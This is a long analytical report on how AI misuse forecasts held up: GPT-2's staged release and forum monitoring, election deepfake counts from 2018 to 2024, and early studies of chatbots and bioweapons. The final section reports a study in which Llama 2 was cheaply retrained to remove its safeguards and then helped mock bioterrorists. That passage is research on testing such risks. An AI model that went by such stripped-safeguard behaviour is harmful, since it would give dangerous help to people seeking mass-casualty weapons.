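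OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to submit papers for review 30 days before publication and let the company block them on safety grounds. The Cornell and Middlebury results were unflattering to a company about to release the model, which is some reassurance that OpenAI did not use the review to suppress unfavorable findings.

The evidence on detection was the least reassuring. OpenAI trained a classifier that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, in a test where half the samples were machine-written. Real platforms have a very different mix. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector misjudged 5% of each kind, it would catch 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, that share rises to about 91%, which helps explain why OpenAI had written in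 August that a usable system would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.

The Middlebury researchers found a partial way around this problem. A detector that almost never flags human writing may miss most of a fine-tuned model's text, but if it flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, investigators have reason to suspect the network. This helps them find a campaign, but not tell whether a particular post was machine-written.

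### What the forum monitoring could and could not find

The evidence most relevant to the February warning concerned the people who might misuse GPT-2, whom Solaiman and colleagues divided into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with few skills and little money, some motivated by ideology and others by curiosity. The middle tier was moderately skilled programmers who could build something like a spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", well-funded and highly skilled groups such as those sponsored by states.

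OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, though there were fewer of them by mid-May, and they seemed to understand little about machine learning. By November it had seen talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from lower-tier actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

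They blamed press coverage of the February announcement for much of the early talk of misuse. If they were right, publicising the danger to start a debate also brought it to the attention of people who might misuse the model, although few of them seem to have been able to do so.

The monitoring is quite good evidence that amateurs were not rushing to use GPT-2, but it revealed very little about the top tier, because state-sponsored groups don't plan operations on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged this, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to mainly affect the low and middle tiers, since a determined state could train its own model, and people in those tiers turned out to be the least ready to do harm.

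The Brown replica offers a rough test of whether withholding GPT-2 made a difference. From late August anyone could download a full-sized model, while OpenAI withheld its own until November. In those ten weeks or so, OpenAI found no significant move towards misuse in its monitoring. This suggests that by then a shortage of capable and interested amateurs was preventing misuse, rather than OpenAI's restraint. The test is weak because the period was short and the replica got much less publicity than GPT-2. It also can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February, when excitement was highest.

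OpenAI's account of its release plan changed slightly between February and November. In November it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan", even though others had published larger models since August, in order to give researchers a test case. OpenAI had hoped to provide a case study since February, but the staged release plan came later. In February it had said that it was not releasing the trained model, and had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

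### The argument over whether withholding was worthwhile

Many academics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A round-up by Packt Hub quotes Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, telling Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, that the company was spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl, another researcher, called the decision to withhold the model a triple win because OpenAI had done good work, made it look more impressive by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, so perhaps people should stop making babies. Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher Gardner knew of had.

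The charge about motive is hard to settle, because a sincere company and a cynical one might both have briefed the press. The objection that others could reproduce the work is easier to check, and it held up well, since the Brown students had shown how easily it could be done. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's own detector complicates this claim. The company built it on a different kind of model, which cannot generate text, and found that it worked better than a GPT-2 of equal size.

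Defenders thought a few months' delay was a minor drawback. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, replied to people who compared GPT-2 with Photoshop that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment that had exposed many details researchers needed to get right. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged a release of its own, applauded the intention but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

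Jeremy Howard, whose account of the academic reaction appeared the day after the announcement, answered "Frankly, I don't know" when asked whether OpenAI should release the model. Howard estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost up to about $100,000 and take another organisation at least a couple of months. Howard thought this delay would give everyone some warning, much as security researchers warn a software maker before publishing a flaw. But it would not stop a foreign government, which Howard considered the most likely serious abuser, and it would keep the model from small organisations that might use it to build defences.

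Howard's practical estimates were good: a full-sized public replica took six months and about half the money he had estimated. He was also sure that people would use the model maliciously, which OpenAI's monitoring did not support in 2019. Critics and defenders of withholding GPT-2 were partly arguing about different potential misusers. Withholding it was nearly pointless from the start if the concern was states, but someone worried about bored teenagers and small-time spammers could reasonably expect a few months' delay to help. In February, nobody had much evidence about how many in either group were interested in using it.

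### What misuse looked like when it came

Solaiman and colleagues noted in November 2019 that it was still difficult to get convincing messages out of a language model without a person checking them. They thought this created an incentive to build an easy public service for producing synthetic text at scale. They called such a service a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. Seven months later OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much more capable successor, through an online interface. It first gave access to a limited group of developers and researchers, reviewed what they planned to build and capped how much text they could generate.

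The misuse that had been missing in 2019 had appeared by 2022. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI wrote that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". It went well beyond political disinformation and included spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

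OpenAI at first limited how much text its models could produce at once because it was worried about long misleading articles, which earlier influence operations had employed people to write. In a pilot study of longer outputs, it then found that these limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content, or increase engagement with it, might be the greater risk.

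OpenAI's February 2019 list of possible misuses included both spam and abusive content, but the company paid most attention to influence operations. What turned up in quantity was closer to ordinary spam, so OpenAI had identified the types of misuse better than it had ranked them. It may have missed some influence operations, since a propaganda agency would hide its activity better than someone selling miracle cures, or would run its own model. But OpenAI had designed its early detection to look for misleading political content and malicious code, so finding mostly other misuse is some evidence of how common each type was, at least among its own customers. OpenAI did not publish counts by type, so outsiders can't say how lopsided the mixture was.

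Influence operations did adopt the technology, but later. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. It saw no sign that the models had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. By October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and propagandists, and found that they mostly added AI to their existing methods to work faster. These reports cover only the accounts OpenAI caught on its own service, and a company has some interest in describing abusers of its product as ineffective.

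Little of the misuse OpenAI warned about in February 2019 came from GPT-2 itself. But OpenAI soon explained the warning as one about language models in general, and on that reading it correctly identified several kinds of misuse that arrived about one to five years later. Generated text deceives nobody unless it reaches readers, which is one reason the campaigns of 2024 achieved so little. Any credit OpenAI gets for being early should be qualified, because the 2019 announcement gave no indication of whether the misuse was one year away or five.

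### Later attempts to limit access

Other developers made similar decisions within months. Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that both wrote fake news and detected it. They published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Zellers explained the decision in The Gradient. He wrote that the danger was "limited right now" because propagandists need text that stays on message, and Grover still took a lot of human labour to steer. He added that a serious adversary could train a bigger model anyway, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000. Like OpenAI, he saw the danger in future models, but he drew the opposite conclusion about present ones, which he thought researchers should have quickly so they could prepare defences.

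Salesforce released its language model CTRL the same year, with an analysis of the social effects of such models. CTRL's control codes let users specify the kind of text they wanted, such as a news story or a review. This addressed the shortcoming that Zellers had found reassuring in Grover. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Salesforce's decision to publish drew on a review process that the Partnership on AI was developing. The debate over GPT-2 therefore seems to have influenced how companies made release decisions, even when they chose to publish.

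In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Such a restriction works only while every recipient keeps the files private. Some people predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. That prediction is hard to score even in hindsight, because OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public three months before the leak. Neither a rise nor a fall in machine-written spam during 2023 would be much evidence about LLaMA unless investigators could tell which model the spammers had used.

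In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a short recording. It kept the model on its own computers and allowed only a small group of partners to use it, citing the risk of misuse. The objection about replication applies here too, because other companies already sold voice cloning. The restriction could keep OpenAI's product from being used in frauds without doing much to reduce the number of frauds.

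The Decoder argues that staged release never caught on, and that companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then launched them, until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. That is broadly right about releasing increasingly large versions of one model. But OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-3, opening it first to a few users and then to more while watching for misuse. Unlike the release of GPT-2's weights, this one could be reversed, because OpenAI could close accounts.

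### Which revisions were genuine

OpenAI's conclusion in November 2019 does fairly well on the five tests. The company said it had changed its belief about how soon amateurs would misuse the model, and it acted on the change by releasing the weights. It also made new predictions, including that language models would take less skill to use and that somebody would offer synthetic text as an easy service. Both of these soon came true. But OpenAI had never published how immediate it "previously thought" the threat was, so nobody outside can tell whether its estimate had moved from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 4%. Replication had also made further withholding largely pointless, so a company might have released the model without changing its mind about anything.

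The 2022 post is the best of the revisions. OpenAI identified the assumption behind one safeguard, described the pilot study that undermined it, and stated its new view that short posts may be more dangerous than long articles. Others can investigate that view. OpenAI also did not claim credit for having listed spam in 2019. It replaced a fear with an observation and changed what it looked for, though it still gave no probabilities.

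Jack Clark, who handled the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, published a personal reassessment in 2024. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, compared with about $50,000 for the Brown replica. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark comparing AI forecasters with financial traders, who may be right about what will happen but have little chance of getting the timing right. Clark concluded from this that people who cannot say when a risk will arrive should be wary of using it to justify policy now.

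Clark had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models. In *GPT2 five years on*, Clark prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to betting confidently on one future, and worries that governments rarely give back powers they have acquired. This change follows from the error Clark admits, though others may think Clark overcorrected. Clark still stood by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's progress and effects more systematically.

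OpenAI's 2025 account, *How we think about safety and alignment*, is much less convincing. The company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI says was its approach to GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, so it favours releasing models and learning from how people use them.

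Miles Brundage, who helped to plan the GPT-2 release and co-wrote both the 2019 report and the 2022 post, rejected this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports Brundage's view that the release was incremental, with lessons shared at each step, and entirely consistent with the approach OpenAI now recommends. Brundage wrote that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He feared that the new account would make people treat safety concerns as alarmist unless somebody could prove an imminent danger.

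The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, though he has a reputation at stake. In its February post, OpenAI justified the decision by the falling cost of fake text and did not mention a sudden leap in ability. The other half of the company's story, that it was rehearsing for more powerful systems, was also a real motive at the time. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was generating one. But a rehearsal makes just as much sense if those systems arrive gradually.

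The 2025 account is an odd reinterpretation because it makes the old decision look worse. It protects the current policy by presenting caution as the product of a theory that OpenAI has outgrown. It names a premise that failed, which would normally count in its favour, but there is little sign that the decision ever rested on that premise. If it did not, OpenAI learns nothing about when to withhold a model by giving the premise up. The blogger thezvi agrees that releasing models gradually is sensible at present, but points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the critics in 2019 were demanding the immediate release of weights that nobody could take back, before anyone knew what people would do with them. The fears about GPT-2 look silly now partly because OpenAI spent nine months checking them.

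## Counts of deepfakes and other AI content in elections, 2018 to 2026

Elections should be a good test of warnings about AI because they happen on known dates, and journalists, fact-checkers and governments watch them closely for fakes. Anyone could check a warning about the 2024 elections after the vote, unlike OpenAI's worry that GPT-2 could write propaganda, which had no deadline.

In practice the checking was harder, because most forecasters warned about AI-made content's influence on what voters believe or do, while most studies measured its prevalence, meaning how much of it circulates. Researchers can count the content at least roughly, but nobody can directly observe its influence.

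### Bets on 2018 and 2020

In a cocktail bet, Rebecca Crootof predicted that a deepfake would upset a campaign somewhere in 2018. That December Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, pointed out in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018) that the American midterms had passed without one. He bet that deepfakes would not make "a significant appearance" in the 2020 elections either.

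Hwang's main reason was cost. Propagandists want to spread as much disinformation as they can for as little money as possible. In 2018 a deepfake took data, computing power and expertise, while a Photoshop job or a false caption took almost nothing. The White House had just shared a clip, made by speeding up real footage, that seemed to show CNN reporter Jim Acosta assaulting an intern. Hwang also thought detection was improving and constant news coverage of deepfakes had made viewers suspicious. He expected the cost to fall but doubted deepfakes would matter much even then, because he thought the real problem was why people believe and share false stories.

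Hwang was right about 2020. *Meme Warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021) reports that deepfakes did not influence the presidential election, and that cruder material did better. One viral video appeared to show Joe Biden wearing a wire at a debate, but the wire was a crease in his shirt. Hwang had sounded more alarmed two months before the vote. In *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*, Hwang and Watts (2020) described manipulated videos as fast becoming a fixture of the campaign. Despite the headline, their opening examples were both misleading edits of Biden footage, and they acknowledged that true deepfakes were not playing a major role so far.

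### What people expected of 2024

By 2023 deepfakes cost less to make, and anyone could create a convincing image or clone a voice in seconds. More than 60 countries, with over half the world's population, were due to vote in 2024. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that many people had predicted a "deepfake deluge". In June 2023 former Google chair Eric Schmidt told CNBC that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because of social media, according to The Information (2024).

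Oren Etzioni, who had thought in 2019 that GPT-2 didn't warrant the fanfare, was much more worried by the end of 2023. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," he told the Associated Press in a story that Fortune (2023) carried on 28 December. He added that he couldn't prove it, hoped to be wrong and was "completely terrified". He said voters could see, for example, a fake video of President Biden being rushed to hospital, or fake bombings. He predicted the tsunami without saying how much misinformation would count as one, and described the hospital video and the bombings only as possibilities.

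Two weeks later the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It linked the change from the previous year to generative AI, and wrote that false information would be "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". This forecast had a date, but it covered false information of every kind, so a low count of deepfakes can't refute it. The ranking also means only that the respondents thought other risks less severe, and they could have thought so while giving all of them a low probability.

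Věra Jourová, the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb" in February 2024. The Munich Security Conference (2024) included the remark, which it credits to the Financial Times, in an analysis of why the feared damage had not occurred. The comparison describes how much damage AI disinformation could do, but not how likely that damage is, so it is a precautionary warning.

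Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made the opposite forecast in 2023. When Meta released LLaMA, they argued that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation. In a later essay, they reasoned that generative AI makes false content easier to produce but not easier to distribute, and that distribution is the bottleneck.

If a propaganda agency spends 10% of its budget writing posts and 90% getting people to see them, free AI writing would let it reach only about 11% more people for the same money. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence on AI and elections, lists three steps in the argument that AI misinformation will sway voters. AI has to produce more misinformation than reliable information, people have to see it, and it has to persuade them. The review treats the second step as the main obstacle, because voters already get more political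 messages than they can take in.

A reasonable objection to this argument is that AI may make distribution cheaper too. A language model can run fake accounts that look less automated than older ones, and it can fill a fake news site with harmless articles that make a few false ones look respectable. The Munich analysts describe both tactics. If they work well, distribution will become less of the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor identify.

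### The Slovak recording and the Biden robocall

People who expected deepfakes to cause trouble in the 2024 elections often pointed to Slovakia. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a well-known journalist. Slovak media are not allowed to discuss election developments in the last days of a campaign, which made it harder for denials to reach voters. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated flatly that a digital fake had "swung" the election, and in January 2024 the journalist Casey Newton predicted that the same would probably soon happen in many more countries.

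De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reassessed the case a year later in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Much of the speculation had started because Šimečka appeared to lead in the exit polls and then lost. De Nadal and Jančárik argue that the polls probably understated Fico's vote because many of his supporters distrusted pollsters and wouldn't talk to them.

The exit polls were poor evidence of the recording's influence, because pollsters question people who have just voted, and the responses would already reflect any votes the recording had lost Šimečka. A gap between an exit poll and the official result points to an error in the poll. A sudden drop in his support between the last survey before the recording and the exit poll would have been better evidence of influence, though still not proof.

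Fico had many other advantages. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, nearly four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, only 18% trusted their government, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. These facts make Fico's victory easier to explain without the recording, but they also mean that many listeners were ready to believe the recording. De Nadal and Jančárik therefore reject the claim that a deepfake swung the election without showing that it had no effect, and nobody seems to have the data to measure the size of that effect.

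They also doubt the common reassurance that misinformation reaches few people. The fake recording seems to have spread widely on Telegram, where outsiders can't easily measure an audience. Politicians who already had an audience shared it too, including Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court.

Four months later, in the most famous fake of the American campaign, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Journalists and officials exposed it quickly, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a single fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. They also doubt that many recipients believed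 the president was calling them. If the call kept one recipient in a hundred from voting, at most 250 votes were lost, too few for a poll to detect but enough to decide a very close local race.

### What the counts for 2024 found

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay to find out whether their forecast or the alarming ones had been more accurate. They reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections worldwide in 2024. For each, they judged whether someone had meant to deceive voters and, if so, what the same fake would have cost without AI.

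Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. In the largest group of these, campaigns used AI to improve their own material, for example by translating a speech. Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each fake in the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

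They also collected figures on "cheap fakes", which are deceptive media made with ordinary editing or taken out of context. In the News Literacy Project's collection of false claims about the American election, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content. One Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. In one Indian example, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

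The European figures are similar. European Commission staff prepared the memo *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) under Jourová's authority, eight months after her "atomic bomb" remark. They found that propagandists and parties seemed to have made little use of AI, and recorded no interference operation capable of disrupting the vote. In the last weeks of the campaign, about 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers identified contained AI-generated content, compared with 5% in the preceding months.

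These counts are fairly good evidence against a deluge of deepfakes, but all of them depend on somebody noticing the fake and recognising it as AI-made. WIRED's list contains only what journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 78 is surprisingly few for a year of elections worldwide and that the database may have gaps. But a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began in September 2023, had only 133 entries. Fact-checkers choose what to check and mostly can't see private messages. In a list of cases, a joke that fifty people saw also counts as much as a recording that half a country heard.

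The cost estimates have a weakness too. Hiring a voice actor for one fake is cheap, but hiring one for each of a thousand different fakes in twenty languages is expensive, and AI's main advantage may be in producing fakes at that volume. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates show that deceivers in 2024 weren't yet using AI for anything they couldn't have done before, but they don't rule out such uses later.

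Asking parties about their own use of AI worked badly. Most of the European parties that answered the Commission's survey stated or implied that they hadn't used AI in their campaigns, and only one, in the Netherlands, confirmed that it had published labelled AI content. Independent investigators collected 131 examples of AI-generated content that parties had shared without a label. Italy's Lega paid to promote such images as advertisements, which reached an estimated 3 million users of Meta's platforms.

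Influence is harder to assess, and the Munich analysts had to rely on comparing election results with opinion polls. They found no clear sign that AI had swung any election. This comparison would detect a large last-minute shift but miss a change of half a percentage point, because polls are often wrong by several points. It would also miss any fake that changed people's minds months before the vote, since the polls would already reflect the change.

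### Explanations for the small effect

In their October 2024 analysis, the Munich authors gave several reasons why AI disinformation had "mostly" failed. Others had offered some of these reasons before the vote, which makes those reasons more credible.

Laws and company rules came first on the Munich list. Big technology companies had signed an accord against deceptive election content in February 2024, several American states had banned or restricted political deepfakes, and the robocall fine may have deterred imitators. This is the preparedness paradox again, and the quiet outcome alone can't show that these measures worked. Some evidence weighs against this explanation. According to the Commission's memo, the European AI Act's rules on deepfakes start in July 2026, so they can hardly have restrained anyone in June 2024. A rapid-response system that let fact-checkers alert platforms produced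 18 alerts during the European campaign, and platforms acted on 12 of them. In a separate study, platforms did not visibly respond to 45% of 1,321 posts that fact-checkers had identified as disinformation.

Before the vote, experts had mostly expected the platforms to do worse than in 2020. The Associated Press story with Etzioni's forecast cites the advocacy group Free Press, which counted 17 policies against hate and misinformation that X, Meta and YouTube had together dropped. Kate Starbird, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, said that the shrinking of moderation teams "sets the stage for things to be worse". People who took that view in 2023 can't easily credit the same companies with protecting the 2024 elections. Comparing platforms could help settle whether moderation made the difference. Meta acted on about 80% of the posts in the study and YouTube on only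 25%, so if it did, AI fakes should have done noticeably better on YouTube.

The tools may also have been too weak. The Munich researchers suggest that AI content still had "room for improvement" and that propagandists were used to their old methods. But they also write in their introduction that AI images, audio and video can seem indistinguishable from the real thing. Weak tools would also contradict the warnings of 2023, when people were frightened because the fakes had become convincing.

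Research from 2020 suggests that poor quality was never the main limit on political deepfakes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans. In one, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news, and some also saw an invented political scandal, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skilled impersonator's performance. The deepfakes were no more deceptive than the other fake news, and people tended to doubt a scandal if it embarrassed their own party. If text works about as well as video, making the video more realistic will not make it much more deceptive. If the weak-tools explanation is right, deepfakes should displace cheap fakes and fool more people as they improve.

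The distribution bottleneck has the best record of the explanations because Narayanan and Kapoor published it in 2023 and other researchers made similar arguments that year. *Don't Panic Yet* draws on some of those researchers' work. The explanation also fits what is known about political advertising. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had real but tiny effects on turnout. The explanation is also consistent with OpenAI's finding in May 2024 that covert campaigns had gained no meaningful audience from its models.

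Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people look for stories that suit their existing views, and that those who want false ones can already find more than they have time to read. In their view, more false stories made with AI would mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. Hwang made a similar argument in 2018, when deepfakes were still expensive. His view held up after the cost fell, since cheap fakes still outnumbered deepfakes in 2024.

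The Slovak recording shows where this explanation is weakest. A fake doesn't need a distribution budget if a politician with a large following shares it. Donald Trump did this in August 2024, when he posted AI-generated images of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts alongside genuine photographs of a real fan wearing one. Trump could have posted edited photographs instead, so on the bottleneck view AI isn't the problem in such cases. But the bottleneck doesn't protect anyone from a fake that a famous person wants to share. The clearest evidence against the explanation would be an anonymous AI campaign that built a large audience without paying for it or having a politician share its content.

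The last explanation is that the harm is real but slow, because people who know that anything might be fake stop trusting what is true. This argument is older than the 2024 elections. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*, which discusses the Acosta clip, raises the fear that people would lose the ability to tell what is real. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote about the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

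People have dismissed real recordings as deepfakes. An Indian politician claimed that an audio clip in which he criticised his own party was a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. After Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, false rumours spread that his address from the Oval Office was a deepfake and that he was gravely ill. Etzioni had imagined a fake video that made people think Biden was in hospital. Nearly the reverse happened, as people called a real video fake because they thought he was too ill to have made it.

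It is much less clear whether such incidents add up to a general loss of trust. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a meta-analysis of studies with more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Nobody has shown that AI caused this excess scepticism. In Slovakia, trust had collapsed before the recording appeared. Warnings about deepfakes may also have contributed by encouraging people to doubt what they see. To confirm that AI content reduces trust, researchers would need to find trust in genuine footage falling faster among people who see more AI content than among similar people who see less. Those who hold this view should say how large a fall they expect and by when.

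### Who changed their minds

Jourová is the clearest case of a forecaster whose own office reported the outcome. After leaving the Commission, she told To Vima that Europe had little time to ensure that AI "does not dictate who becomes president or prime minister". In the interview she didn't mention the finding that AI had played a small part in 2024. Her evidence came from Romania, where thousands of dormant social media accounts suddenly became active before an election. This is serious, but propagandists were using coordinated accounts long before generative AI. She has therefore kept her warning just as strong while changing the evidence for it, which does badly on most of the five tests.

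Etzioni founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that offered the public tools for detecting deepfakes. According to Madrona's *IA Summit 2024*, he said at a technology conference in 2024 that deepfakes had already influenced election outcomes, and gave Slovakia as an example. De Nadal and Jančárik had published their reassessment that August, and Etzioni was much more certain than the evidence allowed. He had been more careful in his forecast for 2024, where he admitted that he might be wrong.

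The World Economic Forum again listed misinformation among the severe short-term risks in 2025. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked misinformation second on the two-year list and "adverse outcomes of AI" only 30th. The Forum suggests that respondents saw the dangers of AI as distant or as part of other risks, such as misinformation. Respondents had become more worried about confrontation between economic powers, and a risk can drop in a ranking because another one has grown, so misinformation's fall from first to second does not amount to an admission that 2024 had gone better than expected.

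Another response was to point to a different harm. Writers at Stanford CIS replied to Hwang and another sceptic that deepfakes had already done serious harm, mostly to women, in ways the public rarely sees. They were right. By one estimate that the Munich authors cite, about 90% of all deepfakes are sexual images or videos of women who did not consent to them, and people have used deepfakes to drive women out of politics. OpenAI found something similar among GPT-3 users, where ordinary spam and abuse were more common than grand propaganda. But this harm doesn't make a forecast about elections correct, and it suggests that the forecasters had been watching for the wrong thing.

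The Munich authors did better than most because they named the prediction that had failed, listed possible reasons and said what they expected next. One of their reasons was that American campaigns were avoiding AI-generated content for fear of damaging their reputations, and they predicted that more politicians would drop this restraint as such content became common. That prediction was specific enough to check, unlike their claim that "the fuse has been lit".

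The sceptics had less to correct, because the 2024 elections largely matched their expectations. Asked whether better technology would eventually make AI disinformation effective, Kapoor and Narayanan answered, "We don't think so." That forecast is bold and has no end date, though they limit it a little by suggesting that their argument about demand fits best in polarised countries where the main parties have similar means of reaching voters. It might fit less well in a country with one rich party and one poor one.

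### Chatbots that argue

Most of the 2024 debate was about images, video and recordings that someone has to put in front of voters. Chatbots are different because people choose to use them, and hundreds of millions already use leading AI systems every week. A company that wanted to influence its users' politics would therefore already have the audience that propagandists lack.

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review, describes experiments in which talking to chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, eased their worries about the HPV vaccine and reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants. In the conspiracy study, the chatbot did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme of secret drug experiments. The reviewers take this as an early sign that the models persuade by supplying facts, which would make them less useful to liars. They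 concede that a model can also pick out true facts that support a misleading conclusion.

These experiments show that AI can persuade people under favorable conditions. The researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation, whereas a voter at home can close the window. One study that the reviewers cite found that AI could match human persuaders person for person when people had to listen, but that ordinary campaign methods were still much easier to use on a large scale. In a 2024 survey, only 7% of people were using generative AI for political news and information.

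For now the bottleneck applies to chatbots too, because people don't yet routinely ask them how to vote. If that changes, the old experiments with political ads will be a poor guide to what happens. The Munich researchers expect the greatest danger from "companion" chatbots, which people treat as friends, because a false claim is more convincing when it comes from somebody they trust. One test of this prediction would be to compare how much the same argument changes people's views when it comes from a companion and when it comes from a stranger.

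## Controlled experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't check warnings about them by counting cases, as fact-checkers counted fakes in the 2024 elections. Instead, they have tested the belief behind the warnings, that AI lets people do things they otherwise could not. They give some people a chatbot and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a dangerous plan or a harmless substitute for one.

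### The warnings of 2023

Dario Amodei gave the most precise of that year's warnings in his Senate testimony of July 2023. He listed large-scale destruction through biology among the medium-term risks of AI, "those we will face in two to three years". Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity specialists and found that the AI systems of the day could supply some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this finding to a "substantial risk" that later systems would supply all of them. He described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest, so the public could not check the extrapolation.

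Amodei seems to have left out his written condition about guardrails when he spoke. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him warning, without that condition, that AI might supply whatever was missing and so let far more people carry out large attacks. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* shortened the claim further, to a fear of AI-made bioweapons "in as little as two years". Senator Blumenthal's summary at the hearing also omitted the condition.

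A month earlier, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) had described a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and explained in general terms how scientists obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified". They gave no date, and the condition is important because they did not think any of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They called the exercise qualitative rather than rigorous, and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

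In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues tested a model with open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, to pose as bioterrorists and ask two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version almost always refused, while a version that developers had retrained for about $200 to remove its safeguards almost always tried to help. No participant learned everything necessary within one to three hours, though one came very close. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not yet reached the point at which releasing their weights does more harm than good. They added, "Future models will," but gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

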